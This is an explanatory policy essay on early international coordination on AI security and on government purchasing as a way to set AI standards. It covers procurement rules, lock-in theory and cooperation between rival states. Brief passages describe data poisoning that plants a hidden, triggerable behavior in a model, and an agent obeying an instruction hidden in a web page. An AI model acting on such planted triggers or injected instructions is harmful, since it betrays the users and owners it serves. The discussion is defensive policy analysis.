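# Early international coordination on AI security and government purchasing as a way to set standards

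## The 2019 proposals and the terms they use

Governments can influence how companies build and protect artificial intelligence (AI) through international coordination on AI security and through public procurement. In international coordination, several governments agree on common rules, tests or expectations. In public procurement, government bodies buy goods and services under legal rules, and a government that buys AI can attach conditions to the purchase. In February 2019 the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended both.

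### What the Berkeley center found and proposed

Jessica Newman wrote the center's report, *Toward AI Security*. She directs the center's AI Security Initiative, according to her profile at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported the main results. Newman compared the AI policies of ten countries (the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) and drew on data from a wider group of 27 with AI plans or policies. Only half of the strategies surveyed discussed the need for AI systems that are "robust against cyberattacks". Two strategies mentioned online disinformation and manipulation. The United States and China, often described as rivals in popular debate, shared many priorities, including international collaboration, transparency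 and accountability, reliable AI systems, and responsible military use of AI.

These figures count what governments wrote down. A government can defend its systems well without mentioning it in a strategy, or promise robustness and then do nothing, so the figure of one half mainly measures official attention at the time. The overlap between Washington and Beijing shows that there were topics on which they could have started a conversation, but not that they agreed. Two governments can both list "international collaboration" without having the same partners or terms in mind.

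Two of Newman's five recommendations to governments concern timing and money. On timing, Newman recommends that governments seek global coordination of AI policy early, because coordination across borders "will be harder to achieve the longer we wait". Newman attributes this to "technological and institutional 'lock-in'", in which a technology or rule becomes so hard to change that it stays in use even when there is a better one. The recommendation covers AI policy in general, including AI security.

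Governments can use their own spending to "establish standards and best practices while promoting AI development and use". Newman's two examples were guidelines for government procurement of AI systems and criteria "such as safety, robustness, and ethics" in programs that fund AI research and development. MeriTalk noted that the idea was broadly similar to an executive order the Trump administration had issued the same week, which prioritized federal investment in AI.

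Newman's other, more defensive reason for the spending recommendation was that transparent and accountable processes for funding and using AI would help prevent misuse in public services and protect officials from weaknesses in the tools they buy. A purchasing rule protects an agency as soon as it receives a safer product, whatever the company sells to others. This is much easier to achieve than establishing a best practice across the industry, which also requires the rule to change what other customers get, an effect known as spillover.

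### Two meanings of AI security

In one sense, AI security means protecting AI systems from attack, theft and tampering. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Belfer Center, Harvard's center for international affairs, opens with the point that attackers can manipulate AI systems into serving a malicious goal. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker plants doctored documents where a developer will collect training data, which gives the finished model a hidden behavior that the attacker can trigger later. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, an article on the website OECD.AI, cites a 2025 experiment by the AI company Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which as few as 250 malicious documents could be enough to do this in models of very different sizes.

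In its other sense, AI security means protecting people from harm done with or by AI systems. For example, a person might use a model to help develop a chemical or biological weapon. The danger then comes from the model working as built, without anyone having attacked or stolen it.

The second sense has gained ground since 2019. On February 14, 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of serious risk, all harms that people do with AI. It also ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. Ten days later, in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, warned that risks might come from "the models themselves"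 as well as from malicious users. The government's use of "security" in 2025 was therefore narrower than the "safety, robustness, and ethics" that Newman wanted funders to ask for, although Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change.

Specialists have also broadened their use of the term. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, write that early work in the field dealt mostly with inputs that fool a classifier and with poisoned data. Their own definition covers everything where cybersecurity and AI overlap, including guarding model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would want to steal), measuring whether models make cyberattacks easier, and containing AI agents that turn malicious. They rank a shared vocabulary among the ten most cost-effective improvements the field could make. Research on national strategies illustrates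 the need. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) sorts government aims under a detailed list of headings, but "Ensure Safety and Security" is a single item beneath human-centered AI. That item could cover both promises to protect models from hackers and promises to keep models from harming citizens.

Newman's findings fall under both senses, since robustness against cyberattack concerns the protection of systems and disinformation concerns the protection of people. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a payment account, also involve both. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, distinguishes attacks that poison or hijack agents from misbehavior that arises because developers cannot yet guarantee reliable conduct. This distinction helps identify the cause of a failure, but a hijacked agent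 that loses a person's money is both an attacked system and a harmful one.

The distinction matters to a purchaser because preventing harmful use may require the supplier to limit what its customers, including the government, can do. In a contract about guarding the system, buyer and supplier mostly want the same thing and argue over cost.

The stakes have risen since 2019 because AI systems now hold more access and are worth more to a thief. On March 2, 2026, Banco Santander and Mastercard announced what they described as Europe's first live payment carried out from end to end by an AI agent inside a regulated banking framework. An agent with that kind of access can lose its owner's money if it obeys an instruction hidden in a web page. Theft of the technology is no longer hypothetical either: Gekker and colleagues point to the conviction of a former Google engineer who stole thousands of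 pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. (Some of these authors work for a firm that sells AI security testing, which is worth remembering when they stress urgency.)

### How a government purchase works

The White House budget office sets out six stages for a US agency buying an AI system, such as one that sorts applications for disability benefits. *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, by the law firm Akin Gump, lists them as identifying requirements, market research and planning, developing the solicitation, selecting a proposal, administering the contract, and closing it out. The agency can address security at any stage, but how much effect this has depends on the stage.

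The agency first writes a specification, a description of what it needs. Under the Agreement on Government Procurement, a World Trade Organization treaty (English text printed in the Dutch official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen, as *Overeenkomst inzake overheidsopdrachten*), a technical specification may lay down a product's characteristics, including its performance and safety, or the methods for producing it. So the agency can specify how well the benefits system must resist tampering and how the supplier must handle the training data. The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires the agency to bring together a team from across its offices, help it draw up a first list of risks, and judge whether the system is likely to be "high-impact". A system is high-impact if its output is the main basis for decisions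 that significantly affect, for instance, someone's access to critical government services. A system that sorts benefit claims could easily qualify. Where practicable, agencies should also ask for demonstrations in conditions close to real use, including the features of their own networks.

Gekker and colleagues warn against telling a company to "adequately protect" its model weights. An auditor can test whether the company meets a requirement for encryption, access controls and a separated network, each with measurable properties.

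The agency then issues a solicitation, the document that invites offers. The CDC's *Contracting Process*, a guide from the US public health agency, explains that solicitations often go out through SAM.gov, a federal website. The solicitation also states the award criteria, which are how the agency will evaluate offers, according to the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the federal government. *Subpart 15.3* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main US rulebook for procurement, requires evaluation factors that fit the particular purchase, represent its most important aspects and allow a meaningful comparison of proposals. The agency then picks the proposal with the best value, which need not be the cheapest. A security condition can be a minimum that excludes any supplier that fails it, or one scored factor weighed against price and speed, in which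 case a weakly protected product may still win.

Contract clauses bind the winning supplier. For example, the budget office requires agencies to have terms that permanently bar a supplier from training commercially available AI on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies often use standard clauses, which can change quickly. At the start of October 2026, GSA issued AI terms for new contracts ahead of formal rulemaking, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The terms were due to take effect on October 19, with some changes that industry groups had requested, as Robles (2026) noted in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. Wakeman (2026), in *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules*, described a rewrite of the rules behind the clauses, with changes ranging from contract protests to security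 requirements.

A contract binds only the parties to it, and the company that signs is often not the one that built the model. The benefits system might come from a consulting firm that rents a model from an AI developer and runs it on a third company's servers. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources* treats subcontracting as an ordinary route into government work. Flow-down terms, which the main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors, are therefore important. Without them, the only promise the agency has about model weights may come from a firm that has never had custody of the weights.

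Last, someone has to check that the supplier meets the requirements. The weakest form of evidence is an attestation, the supplier's own signed statement that it does. An attestation is quick and cheap and identifies who made the claim, but no outsider has checked it. Certification is an independent body's finding that a product or supplier meets a standard. However, a product is certified as it was when assessed, and the developer may replace the model a month later. The agency can also run its own tests and monitor performance after awarding the contract, if it has the staff.

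The budget office's rules contain exemptions that matter for the Berkeley proposal. They exempt the intelligence agencies, AI that forms part of a national security system, and common commercial products in which AI is a minor ingredient, such as a word processor that suggests text. The rules still cover a chatbot on general sale, since AI is its main function. But a government condition could reach the largest number of ordinary users through exempt products like the word processor.

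The procurement treaty largely does not apply to the second half of Newman's spending recommendation, criteria for research funding. The treaty excludes grants and cooperative agreements, so a government that attaches a security condition to a research grant does not have to follow the treaty's rules on treatment of foreign suppliers.

### Practice, standard, requirement and law

Newman's phrase "standards and best practices" combines two things that come from different sources, and purchasing guidelines are distinct from both. A technical standard is a published specification for building, running or testing a product or process. A best practice is a way of working that informed practitioners consider best, whether or not any standard records it. A purchasing requirement is a condition a supplier must meet to win or keep a government contract.

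| | Who writes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Practitioners, often with no single author | Nobody, though ignoring it may cost a firm its reputation |
| Technical standard | A recognized standards body | Nobody, until a contract or a law refers to it |
| Purchasing requirement | The government as buyer | Suppliers that want the contract, and their subcontractors where it flows down |
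| Law | A legislature, or a regulator acting under its authority | Everyone within its scope, including firms that never sell to government |

Engineers at several companies may, for example, encrypt model weights because they think it prudent. A standards body may then write down how to do it and how to test it. This document is still voluntary, as the procurement treaty defines a standard as a document "with which compliance is not mandatory". If an agency copies the text into a solicitation, it becomes compulsory for anyone who wants that contract, but only a law would bind a developer with no interest in government business.

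The budget office's memorandum is harder to classify than any of these because it is addressed to the heads of agencies. It governs how officials buy, and it affects suppliers only through the solicitations and clauses those officials write. It is also easier to undo than a statute. The 2025 memorandum rescinded and replaced an earlier one on the same subject without a vote in Congress.

By following Newman's advice, a government can directly create only a purchasing requirement. That requirement becomes a technical standard if a recognized body adopts it, and a best practice if companies also follow it when selling to other customers.

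## Should governments agree on AI security early or wait?

Newman advises governments to coordinate early, arguing that agreement gets harder as national systems become established. Most critics of early agreement accept that delay has drawbacks, but they think that agreeing on the wrong thing is worse, or that some decisions should never go to an international body.

"Coordination" can mean three things. Governments can share information, such as reports of attacks on AI systems. They can share standards, so that a security test means the same thing in Paris and in Seoul. Or they can accept binding limits, promising not to build or use certain systems, with a penalty for breaking the promise. The case for acting early is stronger for sharing information than for binding limits, because a government can easily stop sending reports that turn out to be useless but cannot easily leave a treaty.

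### Why delay could make agreement harder

The best-known model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. His 1983 paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, begins with an island where cars arrive at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. Each side becomes more attractive as more drivers choose it. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it, and small incentives to individual drivers will not get them to switch.

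The formal version has two new technologies, A and B, and two equally common kinds of buyer, one preferring A and the other B. Buyers arrive in random order, and each picks whichever technology has the higher payoff at that moment. Each adoption of a technology raises its payoff for later buyers. A buyer who prefers A gets a + r·n_A from A and b + r·n_B from B, where n_A and n_B count the earlier adopters, r is what each of them adds, and a is larger than b. That buyer chooses B once B's lead, n_B − n_A, exceeds (a − b)/r. If the preference is worth 10 and each earlier adopter adds 1, a lead of 11 is enough. From then on, both kinds of buyer always choose B. Before that point, the lead rises and falls with the order of arrival, so chance can determine which technology wins.

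Arthur (1989) concluded in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that an economy can lock in to a path that is "not necessarily efficient" and is hard to change with ordinary taxes and subsidies. Buyers' expectations about what later buyers will choose can make lock-in worse.

Security rules for AI can become harder to change once countries adopt them. A country that writes a rule hires inspectors, trains auditors and puts the rule into contracts, and companies redesign their products to comply. A second country that copies the rule spares its exporters from having to meet two different rules, so each adoption makes the next more attractive. If two groups of countries start with different rules, each group has more to lose every year by switching to the other's.

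The analogy is limited because governments can postpone, bargain and amend, while Arthur's buyers must choose when their old machine wears out, cannot bargain with each other, and keep what they bought. The technology that leads early in his model is also not necessarily the better one. A hasty international rule could take the lead and become locked in just as a hasty national one could, so Arthur's work supports acting early only for governments that already have a fair idea of what to agree on.

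Rules also create groups that want to keep them. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) explains that governments would try to turn their national standards into international ones because their own firms have already built products that comply. A firm also collects fees if a standard includes its patents. Certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, can cost more than $100,000 per facility. A company that has paid cannot recover the money, so it has little reason to welcome a replacement standard.

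Cihon's main example of how standards become politicized over time is mobile telephony. After several generations of standards, 5G had become a matter of national rivalry. By one estimate, the American firm Qualcomm held about 15 percent of 5G patents and Chinese companies, led by Huawei, held about 10 percent. US officials blocked a foreign takeover of Qualcomm partly because they feared it would help China shape the standard. AI standards were much less politicized in 2019, and Cihon wanted researchers and governments to engage before that changed.

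But the telephone case only partly supports the claim that delay makes agreement harder. According to Cihon, Europe and the United States had incompatible 3G systems, one standard came to dominate 4G, and the industry seemed likely to start 5G with a single standard. The standards became more uniform even as the politics got worse. Phone makers and network operators converged because they gain a great deal from compatibility. Cihon calls standards like these network standards, and they more or less maintain themselves once they exist.

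Many security rules lack that pull. A company that guards its systems carefully pays the whole cost, but some of the benefit goes to other people a thief would have harmed. Cihon compares this with pollution, where each firm does better by ignoring a standard unless someone enforces it. Some fear a race to the bottom between countries, in which governments compete for AI companies by regulating them less. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records a panel held in New Delhi that February, where the investor Jaan Tallinn described the same problem among companies. He said that heads of leading AI firms have called for a slowdown but cannot slow down alone.

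The theory behind races to the bottom is stronger than the evidence for them. Cihon concedes in a footnote that researchers do not often observe them, because policies and corporate investments change slowly, but argues that the stakes in AI make such inertia less likely. That may be right, but it is a prediction. The theory also applies better to preventing misuse of AI models than to protecting them from theft. A developer whose model weights are stolen suffers much of the damage itself, so it has its own reason to secure them. It suffers much less when a customer uses its model to defraud a third party.

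In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made the classic argument about timing, known as the dilemma of control. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes the best-known wording: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive and slow. Advocates of early agreement usually cite this second point, but the first is the best argument for waiting.

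### The risk of fixing on the wrong thing

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argues that early rules target dangers that may never arise. Kratsios (2026) told delegates in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that a focus on "speculative risks" inhibits competition, entrenches dominant companies and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. He wanted AI to avoid the fate of nuclear power, a source of abundance that the world left unrealized for decades.

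*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, puts the projected early deaths from cancer after the Chernobyl disaster at about 4,000, and deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States at 13,200 in 2010 alone. If caution about reactors keeps coal plants running, it also causes deaths. The same article, however, calls the safety record of civilian nuclear power a remarkable success. It credits precautions, such as several layers of safety equipment, that operators and regulators adopted without being able to calculate the risks reliably, though it allows that they may have adopted too many. The nuclear case shows that early precaution can work even when information is poor, but can also be excessive.

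AI is hard to write rules for because it is what *Social Control of Technological Risks* calls a "weakly defined technology", where one name covers many unlike activities. A rule for anything called "AI" will restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work, or developers will avoid it by slightly changing their methods, as researchers did when legislators tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes similar confusion about what "standards" means and which type would help, despite wide agreement that standards matter for the safety of the most advanced AI.

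Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, made a milder version of this point on the New Delhi panel. When Singapore began handling the Airbus A380, officials had to know how closely another aircraft could safely follow it through the disturbed air. According to Digital Watch, Teo said that they could not settle this by speculation and that turning the science into a workable rule took considerable time. She still asked for better testing tools and standards that work across borders.

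The strength of this objection depends on the risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks* found that societies have managed new technologies fairly well when they caused harm in familiar ways. Burning a new fuel, for example, still releases pollutants that chemists understand. Similarly, model weights are a new target for theft, but intruders get at them through stolen passwords, careless insiders and badly separated networks, which security engineers have dealt with for decades. Governments could agree on controls for these now with little risk of misunderstanding the problem. Harm done with AI is harder to foresee because it depends on what people choose to do with a general tool, and the article ranks such risks among the hardest to manage.

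### Treaties that age and compromises that weaken

Even a correct rule can go out of date. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said in a commentary on the UN Security Council's September 2025 AI debate that the technology changes faster than diplomats can reach consensus, and that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams. Mathias Cormann, who heads the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, also told the New Delhi panel that AI moves faster than policy cycles, but he concluded that developers should sometimes pause to test and monitor their systems.

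The objection applies mainly to agreements that are hard to amend. Cihon notes that two standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE, have formal procedures for updating their standards as technology advances. Treaties can also allow for change. Governments could agree on the Vienna Convention, a framework for protecting the ozone layer, without knowing which enforceable duties they would later add in the Montreal Protocol.

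Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers constantly cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect his proposals for dealing with it. These included keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that are easy to correct (he called this corrigibility), and choosing systems that still perform tolerably when somebody has made a mistake. A government following this advice could act early, but it would look for the rule that is easiest to reverse and might accept one that seems slightly worse today.

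Another worry is that a text many countries can accept will demand very little. Diplomats who need every signature tend to cut whatever any one government dislikes. Standards bodies have less of this problem because their definition of consensus does not require unanimity, and Cihon reports that small wording changes are often enough to reach a compromise. The resulting standard may still be weak, but it sets a common minimum, and individual countries can usually ask for more.

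Trade law could turn a weak early standard into an argument against a stricter national rule. A World Trade Organization agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to use international standards in their regulations where suitable ones exist, and a new international standard can expose an older national law to challenge. In practice the risk looks small. The agreement lets countries deviate for urgent reasons of safety or national security, and in 2015 members filed about 25,000 notices of national measures but brought only six disputes.

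### A worked example of the timing problem

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the right common rule is worth 100 and a wrong one is worth nothing. Each year of delay adds 10 to the burden of switching to a common rule, because countries adopt more rules of their own. Meanwhile, governments learn, so their chance of choosing the right rule rises.

| Year of agreement | Chance of the right rule | Expected value before costs | Switching cost | Net value |
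|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 75 | 20 | 55 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 82 | 40 | 42 |

Governments should wait to agree on AI security as long as another year of learning is worth more than the switching costs that year adds. For example, if successive years of learning are worth 20, 15, 5 and 2, and switching costs rise by 10 a year, the best time to agree is year 2, because a third year of waiting would add 10 in switching costs for only 5 in learning.

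Agreeing in year 2 remains best for any annual switching cost between 5 and 15. Governments should agree at once if the cost is above 20, and wait until year 3 if it is 3. The speed of learning matters as much. If the chance of being right started at the same level but rose by only 0.05 a year, and the switching cost were again 10, each year of waiting would lose value, so year 0 would be best.

Newman and Cihon in effect believe that the figures in the switching-cost column rise steeply. Those who would wait believe that they rise slowly, or that the chances in year 0 are much worse than 0.40. They may add that a wrong rule does active harm. If a wrong rule is worth -50 instead of 0, agreement in year 0 is worth only 10 and agreement in year 2 is worth 42.5, so agreeing early looks much worse. The table also leaves out the damage that occurs while there is no rule, which favors agreeing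 early.

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI security. Collingridge would have objected to the whole second column, arguing that people know too little about a new technology's future to assign probabilities to it.

An early agreement that governments can revise can be better than waiting. Suppose they adopt their best guess in year 0 and review it in year 2, when their chance of identifying the right rule has reached 0.75. Because they all start from the same text, they only need to amend it rather than merge clashing national systems. If the review and amendment reduce the value by 10, the net value is 75 − 10 = 65, compared with 55 from waiting. The advantage disappears if revision reduces the value by 20, as much as two years of delay does. The case for an early revisable agreement therefore depends on whether revision loses less value than delay, which may not be true if the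 review clause requires every party to consent again.

### Who should decide

Some opponents of international rules would not change their minds because of these numbers, since they object to who would make the decision. Axios (2025) reported that Kratsios, speaking at the UN in September 2025, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In New Delhi five months later, he argued that AI governance concerns the needs of particular people "and so it must be local". On this view, countries that join international efforts either get an empty symbol or lose self-determination, and rules written by remote officials make it easier for somebody to use AI for tyrannical control.

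Early international agreement raises a serious democratic concern. Standards bodies give a great deal of influence to experts whom voters cannot remove. A legislature can repeal a bad national law the next year, but a country that regrets an international commitment has to persuade the others to change it or withdraw.

Many heads of state and company leaders at the UN that week still endorsed urgent international collaboration on AI, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. One answer to the sovereignty objection is that collaboration does not require a world regulator. Cihon wrote in 2019 that "global governance does not mean global government", and counted existing trade and coordination arrangements as forms of governance. That answer works for shared information and voluntary standards, which take no legal power from anyone, but not for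 binding limits, whose purpose is to restrict what a government may later decide.

National discretion also benefits some countries more than others. The United States can regulate the leading AI companies directly because they are American, while most countries can only choose among products built elsewhere. In the same Security Council debate, Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global framework to limit the power of "a few countries and private companies", according to the United Nations' meeting summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. China's representative also called for international consensus on governance.

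The US government also wants to shape standards. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to help industry develop secure standards for AI agents, and said that the "gold standard" in AI is made in America. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, points to a July 2025 executive order that seeks worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models. An official who had read Arthur and wanted to win the contest might do the same, building a lead in adoption and letting other countries follow. Kratsios says that the United States will win on merit and does not want to impose global standards. But a country whose hospitals and ministries run on American systems will find American standards expensive to leave, even if no one imposed them. The US position is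 thus consistent with believing in lock-in, though it rejects making the early choice through an international body.

The drawback of this position is that, as Axios warned, the United States may be outside any global agreement on dealing with disasters if AI causes them.

### What rivals can safely share

Security cooperation can make an adversary stronger, unlike cooperation on, say, shipping containers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks. Joint work might advance dangerous AI capabilities for everyone, or help the rival catch up. It might also expose other secrets, for example about the infrastructure that a test of AI cyberattacks is meant to protect. Finally, it might let the rival do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in shared software.

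They then held four areas of technical work against these risks.

| Area | What it involves | Main danger in working with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its training used | Inspectors may learn about a data center's equipment and defenses; a partner may build in a way to cheat |
| Protocols | Writing down agreed procedures and best practices | Governments may bend the text to favor their own firms |
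| Infrastructure | Sharing computers or testing software | A partner may misuse the computers or tamper with the software |
| Evaluations | Testing what a model can do and how safely it behaves | Methods that draw out a model's best performance may also improve the rival's models |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation. Protocols reveal little because they mostly record what all the parties already know. Verification can often be limited to checking a claim the owner has already made. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Evaluations are more delicate because a government that shares a technique for testing models may also be sharing a way to improve them. Asking a language model to "think step by step" began as a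 simple way to get better answers, and developers later built it into some models' instructions.

The researchers based these judgments on examples and ran no experiment. They did not try to weigh the benefits of cooperation, and they did not rule out work in the harder areas. Some testing is harmless to share, such as checking whether a model produces false or biased content, but some verification is not, especially if it requires detailed knowledge of advanced chips.

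AI security can mean protecting AI systems or preventing their harmful use. For protecting systems, one useful suggestion is a common framework for guarding model weights. Governments could agree on which kinds of encryption and hardware to use and how outsiders can check them, while each developer keeps its actual defenses secret. Countries already cooperate this way on cryptography through ISO. Cooperating to prevent harmful use is riskier, because a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains knowledge about building one.

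A government can have reason to want its rival's AI models well protected. A powerful model stolen from a Chinese laboratory, for example, could end up with criminals who attack American hospitals. The United States acted on similar reasoning in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. An accidental detonation would have endangered both countries, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The parallel is imperfect, since a government that hopes to steal from its rival's laboratories has a reason to want them poorly guarded.

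### How early for each kind of coordination

The argument for starting early is strongest for sharing information. A flawed reporting form does little damage, and governments can replace it. Sharing also speeds up the learning that others want to wait for. If it brought the chances in the worked example forward by a year, governments would reach 0.75 in year 1, and agreement that year would be worth 65, compared with 55 in the original best year.

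Some information sharing already happens. According to Digital Watch, 25 organizations in nine countries have reported on their practices under a code of conduct from the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative on AI. Cormann wants to extend this sharing to failures and near misses. That would require countries to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and companies to report events that embarrass them, including those the press never hears about. Rival countries can take part in some of this work. Bucknall and colleagues note that the United States and China were both among the 30 countries behind an interim scientific report on AI safety in May 2024.

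Whether governments should agree on shared standards early depends on what the standards cover. Standards for securing model weights can build on a long record in ordinary information security. According to Cihon, nearly 40,000 certificates under ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, were in force across 159 countries in 2017. Extending this work to model weights doesn't require guessing how society will use AI. A standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release would rest on much weaker knowledge, and governments should expect to revise early drafts heavily. In early 2026, the US government also seemed unwilling to go much further than voluntary standards. Brookings (2026) read the US endorsement of the Delhi Declaration, the closing text of the New Delhi summit, as a sign that the US may support nonbinding cooperation while opposing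 formal global governance.

Binding limits are the hardest case because the arguments for acting early and for waiting are both at their strongest. If countries really are racing each other, only a limit that binds all of them removes the disadvantage of being careful, and each year of waiting gives them more to protect. But binding limits are also the hardest measure to undo if they prove mistaken, and they restrict national discretion the most. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Security Council that "we must act without delay" and sought a binding ban by 2026 on lethal weapons that operate without human control.

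These problems affect narrow limits least. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment concerns who makes one decision, so they did not have to define AI precisely or predict how it would develop. Limits on a model's size or abilities would need a definition that still works after several generations of technology, and inspectors able to check compliance. Governments that eventually want such limits could begin with joint research on verification. This research would not commit them to anything, and without it neither side would have much reason to believe the other's promise.

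## Should governments set AI standards through what they buy?

Newman's spending recommendation is easier to start on than the one about coordination, because a government can attach conditions to its purchases without another country's consent. Few people object when an agency asks for secure products for its own use. People disagree about whether governments should also use their purchases to set standards for a whole industry, including for products sold to customers who had no part in the contract.

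### How buying could change what companies sell

Much of the cost of securing an AI system is the same whether the developer has one customer or a thousand. To guard its model weights, a developer has to design controls, buy hardware and train staff before it signs any customers. A large buyer that announces what it will require gives the developer a reason to spend the money. The US government awarded more than $2 billion in fiscal year 2022 to companies whose services rely on AI, according to *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse*, a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024). Total spending on AI had grown nearly 2.5 times since 2017.

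Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, similarly argue that the US military's annual budget of $916 billion leads suppliers, including foreign ones, to build to its rules. But most of that money buys things other than AI, and a single AI contract can be small. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, puts the median value of more than 600 state AI contracts at about $1 million in *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026). One contract of that size is unlikely to pay for a new security program, though many contracts with the same condition might.

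Selling one product to all customers may also cost companies less than selling two. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyzes this choice for firms that face strict European rules. A firm that has already designed a compliant product for Europe can avoid the cost of a second version by selling that product everywhere, but it then bears the running costs of compliance even where no rule requires it. Selling one product makes more sense if two versions would have to diverge early in development, and less if the firm already sells different versions in different places.

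The same reasoning applies to government purchasing, but whether a requirement also affects a supplier's other customers depends on the practice it covers. Developers often serve many customers with copies of the same model weights. Guarding only the government's copy would achieve little, because a thief could steal another. A rule about where the supplier stores the government's prompts is much easier to confine to one customer.

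A certificate that a company obtains for a government contract can influence private buyers too. Many firms hesitate to adopt AI because they cannot judge its risks. Tomei and colleagues express this with a standard formula for the value of a risky purchase, which in slightly different notation is

value = μ − λσ

where μ is the average return the buyer expects, σ is the spread of possible returns around that average, and λ measures how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a hospital expects a return of 10 from an AI system, with a spread of 6, and its λ is 1. The system is worth 4 to the hospital. If a certificate halves the spread, the system is worth 7, so the hospital would pay up to 3 more for the certified product.

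That only works if the certificate is informative. Tomei and colleagues cite research that identified 43 questionable practices in how AI researchers report their results, so the hospital may find a developer's own test scores reassuring but learn little from them. Royall (2025) pointed out in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* that AI did not yet have the independent laboratories and certification processes that governments rely on in other sectors.

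Supporters also expect officials to get better at testing AI as they buy it. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues want agencies to evaluate models before awarding a contract, monitor suppliers afterwards and train purchasing staff. One office can provide some of the expertise for other agencies. Tillipman's *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, had completed more than 40 assessments of AI models by May 2026. In March, CAISI agreed to support testing for a GSA platform where agencies try out AI tools. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Guidance Platform for AI Acquisition* proposes a website to guide officials through each stage of a purchase, modeled on a Brazilian site that uses a questionnaire to direct officials to the right procedure.

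So far, agencies have not learned enough from buying AI about how to judge it. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues found that after several years of rising spending, agencies still had limited ability to evaluate AI systems and vendors, and did too little monitoring once a contract was in force.

Setting standards through purchasing can also be fast. The Federation of American Scientists calls contract language a "relatively low friction and politically viable tool" because it requires no new AI legislation. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which the governor signed on March 30, describes public procurement as one of the most powerful tools governments have to "shape market behavior". It gave officials 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts.

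The California order is slower and weaker than it may sound. Officials had to give the governor only recommendations by the late July deadline. The certifications are really attestations, since they would let companies "attest to and explain" their own safeguards. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) also notes that the order does not tell agencies to re-examine existing contracts.

Existing state AI contracts matter because some last a decade or more. The Federation analyzed more than 1,000 of them in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77 percent of the provisions were boilerplate. Only 3.0 percent dealt with cybersecurity, 5.3 percent with transparency, and 2.4 percent with fairness and accountability. These are shares of provisions, not of contracts, so one strong security clause in a long contract would barely register. Still, they suggest that states have made little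 use of contracts to set AI standards. A contract term may also arrive late, even if it is quicker to write than a law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that procurement, like traditional rulemaking, often moves more slowly than the technology.

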